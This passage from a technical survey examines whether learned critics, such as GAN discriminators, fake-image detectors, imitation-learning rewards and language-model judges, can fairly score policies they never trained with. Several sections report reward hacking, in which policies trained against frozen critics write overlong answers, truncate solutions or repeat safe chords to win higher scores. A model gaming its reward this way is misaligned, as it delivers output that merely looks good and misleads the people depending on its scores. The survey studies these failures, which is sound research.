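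A GAN run has no natural division into tasks, so Liang and colleagues treat every block of $\alpha$ steps as one. They also multiply the weight of old tasks by a factor $\gamma$ with each new task, because early discriminators are poor and the penalty could lock in their mistakes. With $\alpha = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, a task's weight falls to about a third after 1,000 steps. On the eight clusters, these settings raised a score for quality and variety from 2.8 to 7.7, close to the real data's score of about 7.9. A simpler penalty that protected all parameters equally reached 7.3, so much of the gain came from slowing the discriminator down. In the test with saved sets of digits, the discriminator still forgot earlier fakes, though less severely.

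Thanh-Tung and Tran prefer to make the tasks more alike. If every real example sits at a peak of the discriminator's score, the discriminator can use the same rule to reject fakes on any side of it, whichever generator made them. Penalising steep slopes in the score between real and generated examples is one way to encourage such peaks. With this penalty, the discriminator kept its scores for the fixed group of old digits below ½ throughout the run. This is better evidence for a reusable critic than an improvement in the generator would be, although it comes from small networks and handwritten digits.

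Chen and colleagues gave the discriminator a second task that stayed the same throughout training: identifying whether a picture had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. In their toy classifier, accuracy kept improving and no longer fell to 50% at each switch. In full GAN training, the discriminator's internal features also became more useful for recognising objects, which suggests that it retained general information about pictures. They did not test the discriminator on fakes from other generators.

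### Persistent negatives for language models

In September 2026, Ma and colleagues applied the replay pool to the distillation game described earlier, in which a critic learns to score a teacher's answers above a student's. They call the stored student answers persistent negatives. The student answers that train the critic follow the mixture

$$q_t = (1-\rho)\,\pi_t + \rho\,h_t$$

where $\pi_t$ is the current student, $h_t$ the distribution of stored answers, and $\rho$ the stored share, which they set to one half. Each stored item is a complete comparison, made up of a prompt, the teacher's answer and a student's answer. One round runs as follows.

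1. The student writes eight new answers to each prompt, and the program pairs them with the teacher's answer.
2. The program fills half of a batch of 256 comparisons from the new pairs and half from the pool.
3. The critic trains on this batch.
4. The updated critic scores the new answers only, and the student trains on those scores.
5. The new comparisons enter the pool, which keeps the most recent 4,096.

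Stored comparisons replace new ones, so the critic does no more training than it would without a pool. The pool covers only 16 of the run's 748 steps, so it protects against sudden swings in the student but keeps nothing from the start of the run.

The pool changes the critic's target, because the ideal score is the log density ratio between the teacher and whatever distribution supplies the negatives. Ma and colleagues illustrate this with two kinds of answer. The teacher gives A with probability 0.8 and B with 0.2, and the current student does the reverse. The ideal critic trained only on new answers scores A above B by $\log 16$, or 2.77. If the stored answers are half A and half B, an equal mix of new and stored answers gives A with probability 0.35 and B with 0.65, and the gap shrinks to 2.01. The critic still ranks A above B, but its scores depend less on any one version of the student.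 With only two kinds of answer, the student's update would hardly change, because the update rescales the scores within each group of eight. With more kinds of answer, the pool affects training because it changes some gaps more than others.

The pool also limits the critic's loss on stored comparisons. The total loss is a weighted sum of the losses on new and stored comparisons, and neither can be negative. With $\rho = ½$, the loss on stored comparisons is therefore at most twice the total. If the student switches from made-up answers to refusals, the critic still has to score the recent made-up answers low to keep its total loss low.

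Ma and colleagues justify the pool by weighing bias against variance. They want to approximate the ideal critic for the current student, and they assume that training only on new answers matches it on average but with a large variance. The pool adds some bias, because older students differ from the current one. Pooling lowers the mean squared error if it reduces the variance by more than the square of this bias. For example, if pooling cuts the variance from 0.30 to 0.18 and adds a squared bias of 0.05, the error falls from 0.30 to 0.23. They do not estimate the bias or the variance in their experiments. Any influence of older students counts as an error in this argument, so it supports the pool as a steadier way to judge the current student, not as a way to judge other policies.

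They trained two students, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 192,014 answers from GPT-5 Chat. Three other language models then judged the students on four sets of prompts. A score of 50 means parity with the reference answers. The table gives averages over the four sets, with gains calculated before rounding.

| Student | Judge | Before distillation | New answers only | With pool | Gain from pool |
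|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.1 | 48.7 | 49.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen | Qwen3.5-27B | 41.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen | Gemma-3-27B | 42.4 | 45.1 | 47.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama | Qwen2.5-72B | 46.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 | 1.0 |
| Llama | Qwen3.5-27B | 37.5 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 1.1 |
| Llama | Gemma-3-27B | 39.8 | 43.1 | 45.1 | 2.0 |

Training on the pool helped in all 24 combinations of student, judge and prompt set. Many of these combinations share the same prompts and answers, so they are far from 24 independent results, and each student had only three pairs of training runs. Still, the gains are about as large as some of those from distillation.

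Ma and colleagues also checked, before every update, how often the critic scored the teacher's answer above the current student's, in one run with the pool and one without. The critic had not yet trained on that student, so each check was a small test on a policy one update newer than its data. Average accuracy was 89.4% without the pool and 90.3% with it. The lowest value rose from 41.4% to 46.1%, and the number of dips below 50% fell from six to one. However, each critic judged its own student, so the steadier accuracy with the pool may be partly due to that student being steadier.

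None of this tests the critic on an unrelated policy. The rank correlation of 0.80 reported earlier measures only how much the two final critics agreed on answers from the checkpoint where both runs began. Those answers had no truth labels, so it is unknown which critic was right.

### Critics trained on many policies from the start

A wider pool can come from many separate models. Zhang and colleagues trained $V_0$, the value function described earlier, on about 247 checkpoints for each model architecture. $V_0$ predicts success before the policy has written anything, so it does not judge outputs. *$V_{0.5}$* (2026) warns that $V_0$'s estimates can be biased on unfamiliar prompts.

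Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, trained POLAR, a critic of outputs, on 184 policies, made up of 106 open language models and 78 checkpoints of another, InternLM3-8B. For each prompt, one policy wrote two texts and another wrote one. POLAR takes two texts at a time and learns to score a pair from the same policy higher than a mixed pair. These are origin labels, but there is no fixed reference or opponent, so POLAR has to learn to compare any two sources. In a second stage, people ranked three answers to each of about 150,000 prompts, and POLAR learned to score the second-best answer above the worst when given the best for comparison.

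POLAR therefore needs a reference answer for everything it scores, and its scores reflect wording as well as correctness. Dou and colleagues give the example of counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", with a one-sentence reference answer. Another correct one-sentence answer scored −1.3, while a correct answer that spelled out the word first scored −6.5. The wrong answers scored between −9.5 and −10.9, so the correct answers still ranked higher in this example.

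Dou and colleagues say that the ability to tell policies apart carries over to unseen ones, but their two main tests do not isolate this transfer. One test measures agreement with human rankings. The version with 1.8 billion parameters averaged 74.0%, up from 66.3% before the second training stage, which used human rankings. A conventional reward model 15 times its size averaged 72.4%. For the part of the test that used real users' questions, the answers came from models in the pool or from four stronger models that had also supplied answers for the second stage, so mainly the questions were new.

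The other test used POLAR as the reward for training four policies. The 7-billion-parameter version raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score on 20 benchmarks from 47.4 to 56.3, while the best competing reward model raised it to 49.6. Three of the four policies were in the pool. The fourth, InternLM3-8B-Instruct, was not, but the pool contained the 78 checkpoints of its base model. Its score rose from 56.5 to 63.2 with POLAR and to 60.8 with a critic that lacked the pretraining on many policies, so the pretraining added 2.4 points on a close relative of models in the pool. To measure accuracy on an unseen policy, Dou and colleagues would have had to leave a whole model family out of the pool and test the critic on that family's answers.

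## Image discriminators and imitation rewards tested on unseen generators and agents

The most direct way to test whether a critic can judge a policy it never trained with is to give it that policy's outputs. Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues did this with GANs in *Skill Rating for Generative Models* (2018), although their aim was to measure the generators. If frozen discriminators can judge pictures from generators they never trained with, a tournament between many generators and many discriminators should reveal the best generators, much as chess results do for players.

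### A tournament of generators and discriminators

In each match, a discriminator classifies a batch of one generator's pictures and a batch of real ones. Every picture it gets wrong counts as a win for the generator, so a generator that wins half the time has left the discriminator doing no better than guessing. Without the real pictures, a discriminator could win every match by calling everything fake. Olsson and colleagues summarised the results as an average win rate and as a skill rating from Glicko2, a system for rating players in games like chess. A generator's rating rises more when it beats a strong discriminator.

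The first tournament used a single GAN trained on photographs of house numbers. Olsson and colleagues saved 20 checkpoints of its generator and 20 of its discriminator, then matched every generator against every discriminator, for 400 matches in total. Win rate and skill rating both rose during training, in line with a standard score based on how well a trained classifier recognises the generated digits. When they left out matches between checkpoints far apart in training, skill rating still tracked progress but win rate did not.

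They repeated this with a GAN trained on 70,000 hand-drawn apples. The usual measures work less well on such drawings. One of these, the Fréchet distance, uses a network trained for another purpose to extract features from real and generated pictures, then compares the features' averages and how they vary together. It stopped improving at iteration 1,300, although the drawings were still getting visibly better. The skill rating kept rising, probably because the discriminators had learned their features from apples.

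The second tournament is closer to the question here, because three of its six models were judged only by discriminators trained against other models. All six were trained on pictures of house numbers: an ordinary GAN, two GANs with different training losses, two GANs that also use the digit's label, and PixelCNN++, which builds a picture pixel by pixel and has no discriminator. Only the first three GANs supplied discriminators, 20 checkpoints each, because the discriminators of the label-using GANs need a label for every picture.

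The skill rating ranked one of the label-using GANs highest among the generators, just below real photographs, followed by the other label-using GAN and the ordinary GAN. The Fréchet distance placed the top-rated GAN below those two but otherwise gave the same order, including for PixelCNN++. The classifier score rated the same GAN above real photographs and put PixelCNN++ below two of the GANs. In their own informal judgement, Olsson and colleagues thought the skill rating's order best matched what they saw in the pictures.

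This is good evidence that a group of discriminators can rank unfamiliar generators, but weaker evidence about any single discriminator. Each rating combines the judgments of up to 60 discriminators, and leaving one out makes little difference. All the models also learned from the same photographs, and the three GANs that supplied discriminators had similar designs. The real photographs scored only slightly higher than the best generated ones, whereas an earlier version of the experiment, which used different normalisation in the discriminators, showed a much larger gap. The order of the ratings may therefore be more reliable than the gaps between them. Because each judgment concerns a single picture, a generator that produced the same excellent picture every time would score well.

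### Where the discriminators failed

Olsson and colleagues also tried a task that a generator can master, imitating a bell-shaped distribution with several correlated variables. The generator was nearly perfect by iteration 8,000. Discriminators from that point on could not usefully judge even the poor generators from early in the run. Once a generator is perfect, training gives its discriminator no reason to keep what it has learned.

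A discriminator from a separate Chekhov GAN, which had trained against ten past generators at a time, could still judge early generators after its own generator had become nearly perfect. It also rated the generators from the ordinary run, which it had never trained against, and its ratings matched their true errors better than the ratings from that run's own discriminators. This is a clear success on unseen policies, but the task was very simple and both runs were learning the same distribution.

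Training also does not force a discriminator to classify an output as fake when it resembles neither the real data nor the fakes used in training. Olsson and colleagues tested this by damaging real photographs of house numbers in six ways, at nine strengths each, and having the discriminators from the three GANs rate them.

Random noise received extremely low ratings, perhaps because generators often produce noisy pictures early in training, so the discriminators had learned to reject them. Blur made little difference, which may be because many of the real photographs are blurry. A few small black rectangles lowered a photograph's rating more than many did. Photographs that were mostly or entirely black scored only slightly worse than photographs that had been lightened, probably because the discriminators had never had to reject all-black pictures.

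Olsson and colleagues report the transfer between GANs as an observation and offer no theory of when to expect it. They suggest that discriminators that measure distance from the real data might reject unfamiliar images more reliably.

### Detectors trained on one generator

Synthetic-image detectors are also discriminators, but they train against generators that don't change in response. Forgetting therefore doesn't affect the results, which makes these detectors a cleaner test of whether learning one generator's flaws helps a critic recognise another's images.

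Early results were poor, with some detectors near chance on a new generator. Wang, Zhang and colleagues got much better results in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now* (2019). They trained a standard image classifier on 720,000 pictures, half of them real and half from 20 copies of ProGAN, a GAN design, with each copy trained on one category of picture. They then tested the classifier on ten other generators. For some versions of the classifier, they randomly blurred or compressed the training pictures. The table gives average precision for six of the ten generators. Average precision measures how well the detector ranks fakes above real pictures, with 50 for guessing and 100 for a perfect ranking.

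| Test generator | Trained on unaltered pictures | Trained with blur and compression |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN | 96.3 | 98.5 |
| BigGAN | 72.2 | 88.2 |
| CycleGAN | 84.0 | 96.8 |
| GauGAN | 67.0 | 98.1 |
| SAN (enlarges photographs) | 93.6 | 63.9 |
| DeepFake (swaps faces) | 98.2 | 66.3 |

The two detectors have similar averages over all ten unseen generators, 89.1 without blur and compression and 89.8 with them, but they fail on different generators. Both score 100 on pictures from ProGAN, the training generator, so a test on those pictures could not have revealed the difference.

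Variety in the training data mattered more. With blur and compression, increasing the number of ProGAN picture categories from two to sixteen raised the average score on unseen generators from 79.6 to 90.5. Part of this gain may come from having more pictures, since each category added 36,000. A replication, *[RE] CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot...for now* (2021), matched the original results and improved on them.

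Wang and colleagues suggest that the generators of the time shared systematic flaws. All eleven built their pictures by repeatedly enlarging and filtering a smaller image, which can leave similar traces. If so, a detector that relies on these traces will fail on a generator that doesn't leave them. The 2023 study *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* found such failures on diffusion models. It instead trained only a simple classifier on top of CLIP, a network already trained on pictures and their captions, but this detector also worked on only a limited range of generators.

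### Thousands of generators

Park and Owens (2024), in *Community Forensics*, tested several detectors on 21 generators that they had kept out of their own training data. Eleven were commercial systems, including versions of DALL·E, Midjourney and Imagen. They compared the two detectors just described with detectors trained on two existing collections, RED140 and GenImage, and with their own detector, trained on 2.7 million generated images and as many real ones.

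| Detector | Generators in training | Average precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 20 copies of ProGAN | 53.7 | 51.3% |
| CLIP-based detector from 2023 | ProGAN | 59.2 | 54.0% |
| RED140 | 140 | 76.4 | 56.2% |
| GenImage | 8 | 91.2 | 81.8% |
| Park and Owens | about 4,780 | 98.7 | 89.2% |

The ProGAN detectors were close to guessing on these newer generators. The number of training generators can't explain all the results in the table, because training on eight generators worked much better than training on 140. GenImage, the set with eight generators, has ten times as many images as RED140, and its generators are more recent. One of them, Midjourney, is also in the test. The detectors also differ in design, except that Park and Owens trained the RED140 detector with their own procedure.

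The accuracy column is lower than the ranking column in every row. RED140's detector ranks fakes above real pictures fairly well, but its accuracy is only 56% because its threshold is badly placed for the new generators. A critic may therefore still be useful for choosing between an unseen policy's outputs, even when it is no longer useful for accepting or rejecting them one at a time.

Park and Owens trained detectors on pictures from 3 to 3,333 generators, keeping the number of training pictures at 100,000 to isolate the effect of the number of generators. All the generators were latent diffusion models, which generate a compressed version of a picture and then decode it, and many were variants of the same model, Stable Diffusion. Performance rose steadily with the number of generators and began to level off after about 1,000. It improved on every type of test generator, and most on types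 missing from the training data, such as GANs. Training on many generators can therefore make a detector less dependent on any one generator's quirks, even when the generators are closely related.

Detectors gained far more per generator when the training set included different kinds. A detector trained on 19 hand-picked generators of several types did about as well on the commercial systems as one trained on all 4,763 latent diffusion models, with fewer than half as many pictures. A detector trained on both sets did better than either. This is a strong argument for training a critic on a few very different policies before adding more variants of the same one.

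Park and Owens warn that their detector still makes too many errors for many critical uses. At 89.2% accuracy, it misclassifies about one picture in nine. The detectors are also trained only to tell whether a picture is synthetic, so a high score for a picture from an unseen generator would not mean the picture was good.

### Training a new agent on an old reward

Adversarial imitation learning applies the GAN game to behaviour. An expert supplies recordings of situations and the actions taken in them. An agent (the policy) acts in the same environment, and a discriminator learns to tell its behaviour from the expert's. The discriminator's score is the agent's reward. In the original method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the discriminator takes a situation $s$ and an action $a$. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that the discriminator's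 log-odds approximate the log density ratio between expert and agent for that pair. The ideal reward therefore changes whenever the agent does.

Researchers in this field have a demanding test for whether a learned reward is more than a by-product of one training run.

1. They train an agent and a discriminator together until the agent imitates the expert well.
2. They freeze the discriminator and discard the agent.
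3. They train a new agent from a random start, with the frozen discriminator's score as its only reward.
4. They measure the new agent with the task's true reward, which the training never used.

Step 3 can use the original environment or a changed one. In both cases, the new agent starts with clumsy behaviour of a kind the discriminator has not trained on for a long time. The agent then optimises against the frozen discriminator, which creates a risk of reward hacking.

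In *EvIL*, Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) trained new agents to control simulated walking robots, using rewards learned by ordinary adversarial methods. The rewards failed to train the agents well even in the original environment. On a four-legged robot called Ant, the new agent ended with a negative true reward, and on three other robots it stopped improving well short of the expert. Sapora and colleagues contrast this with older methods of inverse reinforcement learning, which infer a reward from an expert's behaviour. Those methods train a policy to completion after every change to the reward, so retraining is part of the procedure. Modern methods save time by taking only a few policy steps between changes, but lose the assurance that the final reward can train an agent by itself.

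To fix this, Sapora and colleagues trained the discriminators on everything the agents had done since the start of the run, averaged the rewards from five discriminators paired with five agents, and occasionally reset an agent to a random state so that the discriminators were trained on beginners' behaviour again. New agents trained much better with the resulting rewards but learned slowly on two of the robots, so the researchers added a second training stage to speed up learning.

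### Taking the policy out of the reward

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the form of the discriminator instead. Their method, AIRL, uses

$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a\mid s)}$$

where $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the agent's probability of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. The program already knows this probability and simply fills it in, so only $f$ has to be learned. The log-odds of this discriminator are $f(s,a) - \log\pi(a\mid s)$.

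Suppose the expert turns left at a junction 80% of the time and the agent 50% of the time, and both reach the junction equally often. The ideal log-odds for a left turn are $\log(0.8/0.5)$, or 0.47. Adding back the log of the agent's probability, $\log 0.5$, gives $f = \log 0.8$, or $-0.22$. Once the agent also turns left 80% of the time, the ideal log-odds fall to 0, but $f$ is still $\log 0.8$. An ordinary discriminator would then give a new agent no training signal, whereas $f$ would still reflect how often the expert turns left. $f$ equals the log of the expert's probability only when agent and expert reach each situation equally often. Otherwise, it also includes the log ratio of their visit frequencies.

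This makes the reward independent of the agent but not of the environment. In one of Fu and colleagues' tests, an agent has to go round a wall to reach a goal. The way round is on the left during training, so $f$ rewards moving left. If the wall then moves so that the way round is on the right, the old reward leads the new agent into a dead end.

The underlying difficulty is that many rewards explain the same behaviour. If $\Phi$ is any function of the situation, one can add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward, where $s'$ is the next situation and $\gamma$ the discount on future reward, without changing the best policy. Researchers call this reward shaping. It is harmless in the original environment, but it can mislead an agent in a new one where the same actions lead elsewhere. Fu and colleagues therefore split $f$ into two learned parts:

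$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The function $h$ can absorb the shaping, and $g$ is the reward to keep. $g$ provably equals the true reward up to a constant if training reaches its optimum, the environment is deterministic, the true reward depends only on the situation, and the environment meets a "decomposability" condition. Two situations are linked if some third situation can lead to either of them in one step, and the condition requires chains of these links to connect every pair of situations.

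In small random environments with 16 situations, $g$ recovered the true reward. A version of AIRL whose reward also depended on the action trained new agents that were barely better than random. In the maze, only AIRL with the restricted reward consistently led new agents to the goal after the wall had moved. In a harder test, Fu and colleagues learned a reward from a healthy Ant, then disabled and shrank two of its legs. A new agent trained on this reward turned to face forwards and crawled with its hind legs, scoring 130.3. Training on the true reward gave 315.5, and reusing a GAIL policy from the healthy Ant gave −58.8. The learned reward therefore worked for a body and a way of moving that were absent from its training, though much less well than the true reward.

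The restriction can also make imitation worse in the original environment. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, the AIRL agent scored 891.9 with the restricted reward and 1839.8 with the unrestricted one. The expert scored 1811.2.

*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) questions whether the decomposability condition is enough to recover a reward, using a three-state example. From the middle state, the agent stays put or moves to either outer state, each with probability ⅓, and it can never leave an outer state. The condition holds because the middle state links all three. But if the probabilities are the same for every action, the expert's choices can't reveal which outer state it prefers, so no method could recover the reward from them. Zhang and colleagues propose a stricter condition, which they expect most real environments to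 meet, although checking it requires knowing how the environment works.

They also argue that the choice of learning algorithm can make the learned reward depend on the policy again. Soft actor-critic gives the agent a bonus for acting unpredictably. They calculate that when AIRL uses this algorithm, the reward it recovers contains an extra term made from the policy's log-probabilities, which depend on the original environment. They recommend learning the reward with an algorithm that has no such bonus and using soft actor-critic only to train the new agent.

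In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents with different settings. They found that AIRL's special term, which includes the policy's probability in the discriminator, also significantly hurt performance. This happened mainly with soft actor-critic, which learns from stored behaviour. Much of that behaviour came from older versions of the agent, and the term probably did harm because the current probabilities don't apply to them. Orsini and colleagues point out that they measured only imitation, while Fu and colleagues had designed the term for reusable rewards. Some newer methods leave the term out. *TAD* (2026), which trains robot policies from a teacher's recordings, uses the discriminator's log-odds as the reward without AIRL's full structure.

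### Why old rewards mislead new agents

Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, attribute the failure of learned rewards to two kinds of dependence. Shaping makes the reward depend on the dynamics, or how the environment responds to actions. The reward also depends on the policy because the discriminator forgets, and by the end of a run it may no longer recognise a clumsy agent.

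In one experiment, a GAIL agent was trained on HalfCheetah and its discriminator was saved every five iterations. A second agent was trained on the true reward, and its behaviour was saved at every iteration. Each saved discriminator then scored all of the second agent's saved behaviour. Early discriminators classified poor behaviour as non-expert, but late ones mostly didn't. The final discriminators gave poor behaviour a higher reward than good behaviour, so training a new agent on their rewards would have encouraged poor behaviour.

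A discriminator can train one agent very well and still rank another agent's behaviour backwards. In the same study, GAIL agents on HalfCheetah scored 4,252 while training with their discriminator, above the expert's 3,930, so nothing in the original run would have revealed the problem.

Luo and colleagues' method, DARL, addresses both problems. To reduce the dependence on the policy, it saves the discriminator every five iterations of a 500-iteration run and averages the rewards from all the saved versions. To reduce the dependence on dynamics, it gives the discriminator a compressed description of the situation and action, and penalizes how much information the description contains about the next situation.

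DARL was compared with other methods on four simulated robots, with gravity ranging from about half its normal strength to nearly twice. Reward consistency, the measure used, is the proportion of a new agent's updates for which the learned reward and the true reward agree on whether the agent got better or worse. "GAIL with full replay" trains its discriminator on everything the agent has done, while the other methods keep roughly the last ten iterations. "GAIL with a bottleneck" limits how much information about the input reaches the discriminator's final layers.

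| Robot | DARL | AIRL, situation only | AIRL, situation and action | GAIL | GAIL with full replay | GAIL with a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Hopper | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Walker2d | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

DARL's rewards were the most consistent on every robot, and agents trained on them did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Full replay helped on three robots but made results much worse on HalfCheetah, so keeping a pool of old behaviour does not reliably help. AIRL did poorly even in its restricted form, probably in part because these tasks penalize large movements, which makes the true reward depend on actions as well as states. The consistency figures are not strictly comparable, because each reward trained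 its own agent and was scored on that agent's path.

The results under unchanged gravity are the most relevant to unseen policies, because only the agent is new. New agents trained on DARL's rewards reached the expert's level on three robots. On the fourth, Hopper, the average of saved discriminators worked better without the penalty. On HalfCheetah, the average without the penalty was enough to train a new agent under normal gravity but was useless when gravity changed. Saving old critics therefore seems to deal with a critic's dependence on the policy it was trained against, while the penalty is needed for a new environment.

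The best strength for DARL's penalty ranged from 0.0003 on two robots to 1 on Ant, and users without access to the true reward would find it hard to choose a value. When Luo and colleagues changed both gravity and the damping in the robots' joints, the new Ant agents did much worse than an old GAIL policy transferred without retraining.

Another approach is to train the reward without using the agent's behaviour. In *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) add varying amounts of random noise to an expert's recorded movements and, before training any agent, train a network to estimate how close any movement is to the originals. In a simple maze, a discriminator's reward for the same movement changed as the agent changed during training, while the NEAR reward stayed fixed. On simulated humanoids, agents trained with NEAR performed comparably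 to those trained with a leading adversarial method. However, the reward measures only resemblance to the expert, so it would give a low score to a new agent that found a different and equally good way to do the task.

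## Language-model critics on later checkpoints of the same policy

Learned rewards for robots often failed on a new agent's early, clumsy behaviour. With language models, researchers have mostly tested critics on later checkpoints, by freezing a critic and continuing to train its policy. In most of these studies the frozen critic also supplies the reward, so the later checkpoints have been trained to score well with it.

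### A discriminator frozen after warm-up

Chi and colleagues compared a frozen discriminator with a co-trained one in their distillation game, where a student model learns to imitate a teacher, GPT-5-Chat. For the frozen version, they fine-tuned the student on the teacher's answers for one pass through the data, then held the student fixed while they trained the discriminator on its answers for two passes. They then froze the discriminator and resumed training the student, with the discriminator's score as the reward. After about 300 steps, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, while the teacher's answers averaged 329 on the main test prompts. Training with the co-trained discriminator stayed stable for thousands of steps.

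The frozen discriminator had plenty of training, so the more likely cause is poor coverage in its training data. Neither the teacher nor the warmed-up student often wrote very long answers, so the data contained little information about how to score them. A 7-billion-parameter student that only learned to copy the teacher's answers averaged 320 tokens, slightly fewer than the teacher, so comparing the two would not teach a discriminator to penalise length. A co-trained discriminator trains on overlong answers as soon as the student starts to write them, which pushes their scores below those of the teacher's answers.

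Co-training did not fully stop answers from getting longer. The co-trained 7-billion-parameter student averaged 414 tokens, up from 345 before distillation. Chi and colleagues chose their final checkpoints partly for acceptable length, so this average may understate the growth.

The comparison is good evidence that a frozen discriminator can fail quickly when a policy optimises against it. It does not show how well either discriminator would judge an unrelated model, because each scored only its own student. Even the co-trained discriminator's accuracy is unknown, since stable training is only indirect evidence of good judgement.

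A discriminator can also be poorly matched to its student at the start of training. When Chi and colleagues skipped the discriminator's warm-up but kept the student's, the student scored 49.0 on the main test instead of 50.8, slightly worse than with fine-tuning alone (49.2). Doubling the discriminator's size from 7 to 14 billion parameters didn't help either, and the same student scored 50.5.

A co-trained discriminator has also limited reward hacking in music. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to play chords under a live melody, with fixed reward models scoring how well the chords fitted the melody. With those rewards alone, the policy repeated a few safe chords. They then added a discriminator trained to distinguish the policy's chord sequences from those in the training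 data, which restored variety without reducing harmony.

Their schedule mixes freezing with co-training. After the first 200 steps, the discriminator trains only if its average reward over the last three policy updates exceeds 1.0, which corresponds to rating a sequence about 63% likely to be real. Otherwise it stays frozen, because a discriminator that becomes too strong for the policy gives it little guidance. Wu and colleagues compared this schedule only with using no discriminator, so a permanently frozen one might have provided some of the same benefit.

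### Ranking that holds while the threshold drifts

Some frozen critics stay useful for longer. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on mathematics, using an answer key as the reward, and trained a value function (the critic) alongside it. At the end of a solution the policy has nothing left to write, so the critic's score there estimates whether the solution is correct, which makes it a verifier trained on correctness labels. They froze the critic after 800 steps, went back to the policy from step 700, and trained it for more than 300 further steps with the frozen critic as the only source of reward.

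Li and colleagues converted the critic's score into a reward of 1 or 0 for the policy. They first subtracted a correction for length, because the critic gave longer solutions lower scores even when they were equally correct, and then compared the result with a threshold. After 300 steps, one of the policies trained this way averaged 41.1% on four test sets, compared with 40.0% for the starting policy and 41.8% for a policy trained for the same time on the answer key.

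Li and colleagues also checked the frozen critic on solutions from the changing policy. In the runs they scored, the critic did not get significantly worse at ranking correct solutions above incorrect ones, but its threshold became too lenient. The share of solutions it accepted exceeded the share that were correct by at most 1 percentage point at the start and by about 5 points by step 300. As with the image detectors, this shift hardly affects picking the best of several solutions, but it makes the critic accept more wrong ones when it judges solutions one at a time.

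This is a fairly gentle test because the policy had changed little. Its success rate on training problems rose only from about 52% to between 53% and 54%. The same critic failed badly in a harder test, in which Li and colleagues used its raw score as the reward. The policy shortened its answers by 73% within 100 steps and lost 17 points on held-out problems, while the critic's average score climbed to 0.70 above the true success rate.

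With the length correction but no threshold, one policy reached 29.2% on the AIME 2026 competition test, compared with a best result of 25.0% from training on the answer key. It then fell to 16.2%, below its starting level. By then, almost none of its training solutions finished within the length limit, and the critic's ranking had become measurably worse. A yes-or-no reward prevents much of this because a policy gains nothing by pushing a score further above the threshold.

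*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports another frozen judge that stayed reliable. The judge was calibrated on data from four other language models and then supplied the reward for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy. Over 100 steps, the average reward it gave stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. Training again put limited pressure on the judge, because in 57% of the groups of eight answers, all were right or all were wrong, and the rewards in those groups gave the policy almost nothing to learn from.

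These two critics learned or estimated whether an output was correct, while Chi and colleagues' discriminator learned to tell where an output came from. This may explain part of the difference in results, but the tasks, the amount of optimisation and the form of the reward also differ, and no experiment has varied only the labels. Retraining a critic on reweighted old labels, as described earlier, is an intermediate option between freezing it and collecting new labels.

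### More accurate judges, worse policies

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* that the critic with the highest accuracy on a fixed test set can be the wrong one to freeze. They trained language models to say which of two short stories from Reddit is better, using labels from a 32-billion-parameter reference judge that was itself trained on readers' votes. They then froze each smaller judge and used it to train a story-writing policy on pairs of the policy's newest stories. The judges had never trained on that policy's stories, so every checkpoint was new to them.

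Some judges gave a verdict immediately and others wrote out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges agreed more often with the reference judge on the fixed test, at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Yet the immediate judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons, measured by each policy's peak rating from the reference judge. The average advantage was 126 points on the Elo scale used in chess, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. In five of the eight, the advantage remained clearly above zero when Raychev and colleagues resampled the comparisons.

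The same thing happened within a single judge's training. A reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters was 79.2% accurate after 250 steps and 82.3% accurate after 300, but the 250-step version trained the stronger policy. This was one set of runs, so the 250-step stopping point has no general significance, but the result is a reason not to always take the last and most accurate checkpoint.

In one training run, a frozen judge became less reliable as its policy changed. Between steps 320 and 460 of the policy's training, the judge, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model, raised its rating of the policy from 1,808 to 1,972, while the reference judge's rating fell from 803 to 501. The two ratings are on different scales, so only their directions can be compared. At step 460, the reference judge gave a higher rating, 542, to a policy trained with the original, untrained judge, but at step 450 it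 had rated that policy lower.

Raychev and colleagues do not identify the cause. The two kinds of judge differ in training method as well as format, since the immediate judges learned from labelled examples and the reasoning judges learned by reinforcement learning. One hypothesis is that because reinforcement learning rewards only the final verdict, a judge may learn reasoning that leads to the right answer on human stories but not on the policy's. Two judges with the same average accuracy can also push a policy in different directions if they misjudge different pairs, which fits Razin and colleagues' proof that accurate ranking is not enough to make a judge good for training a policy.

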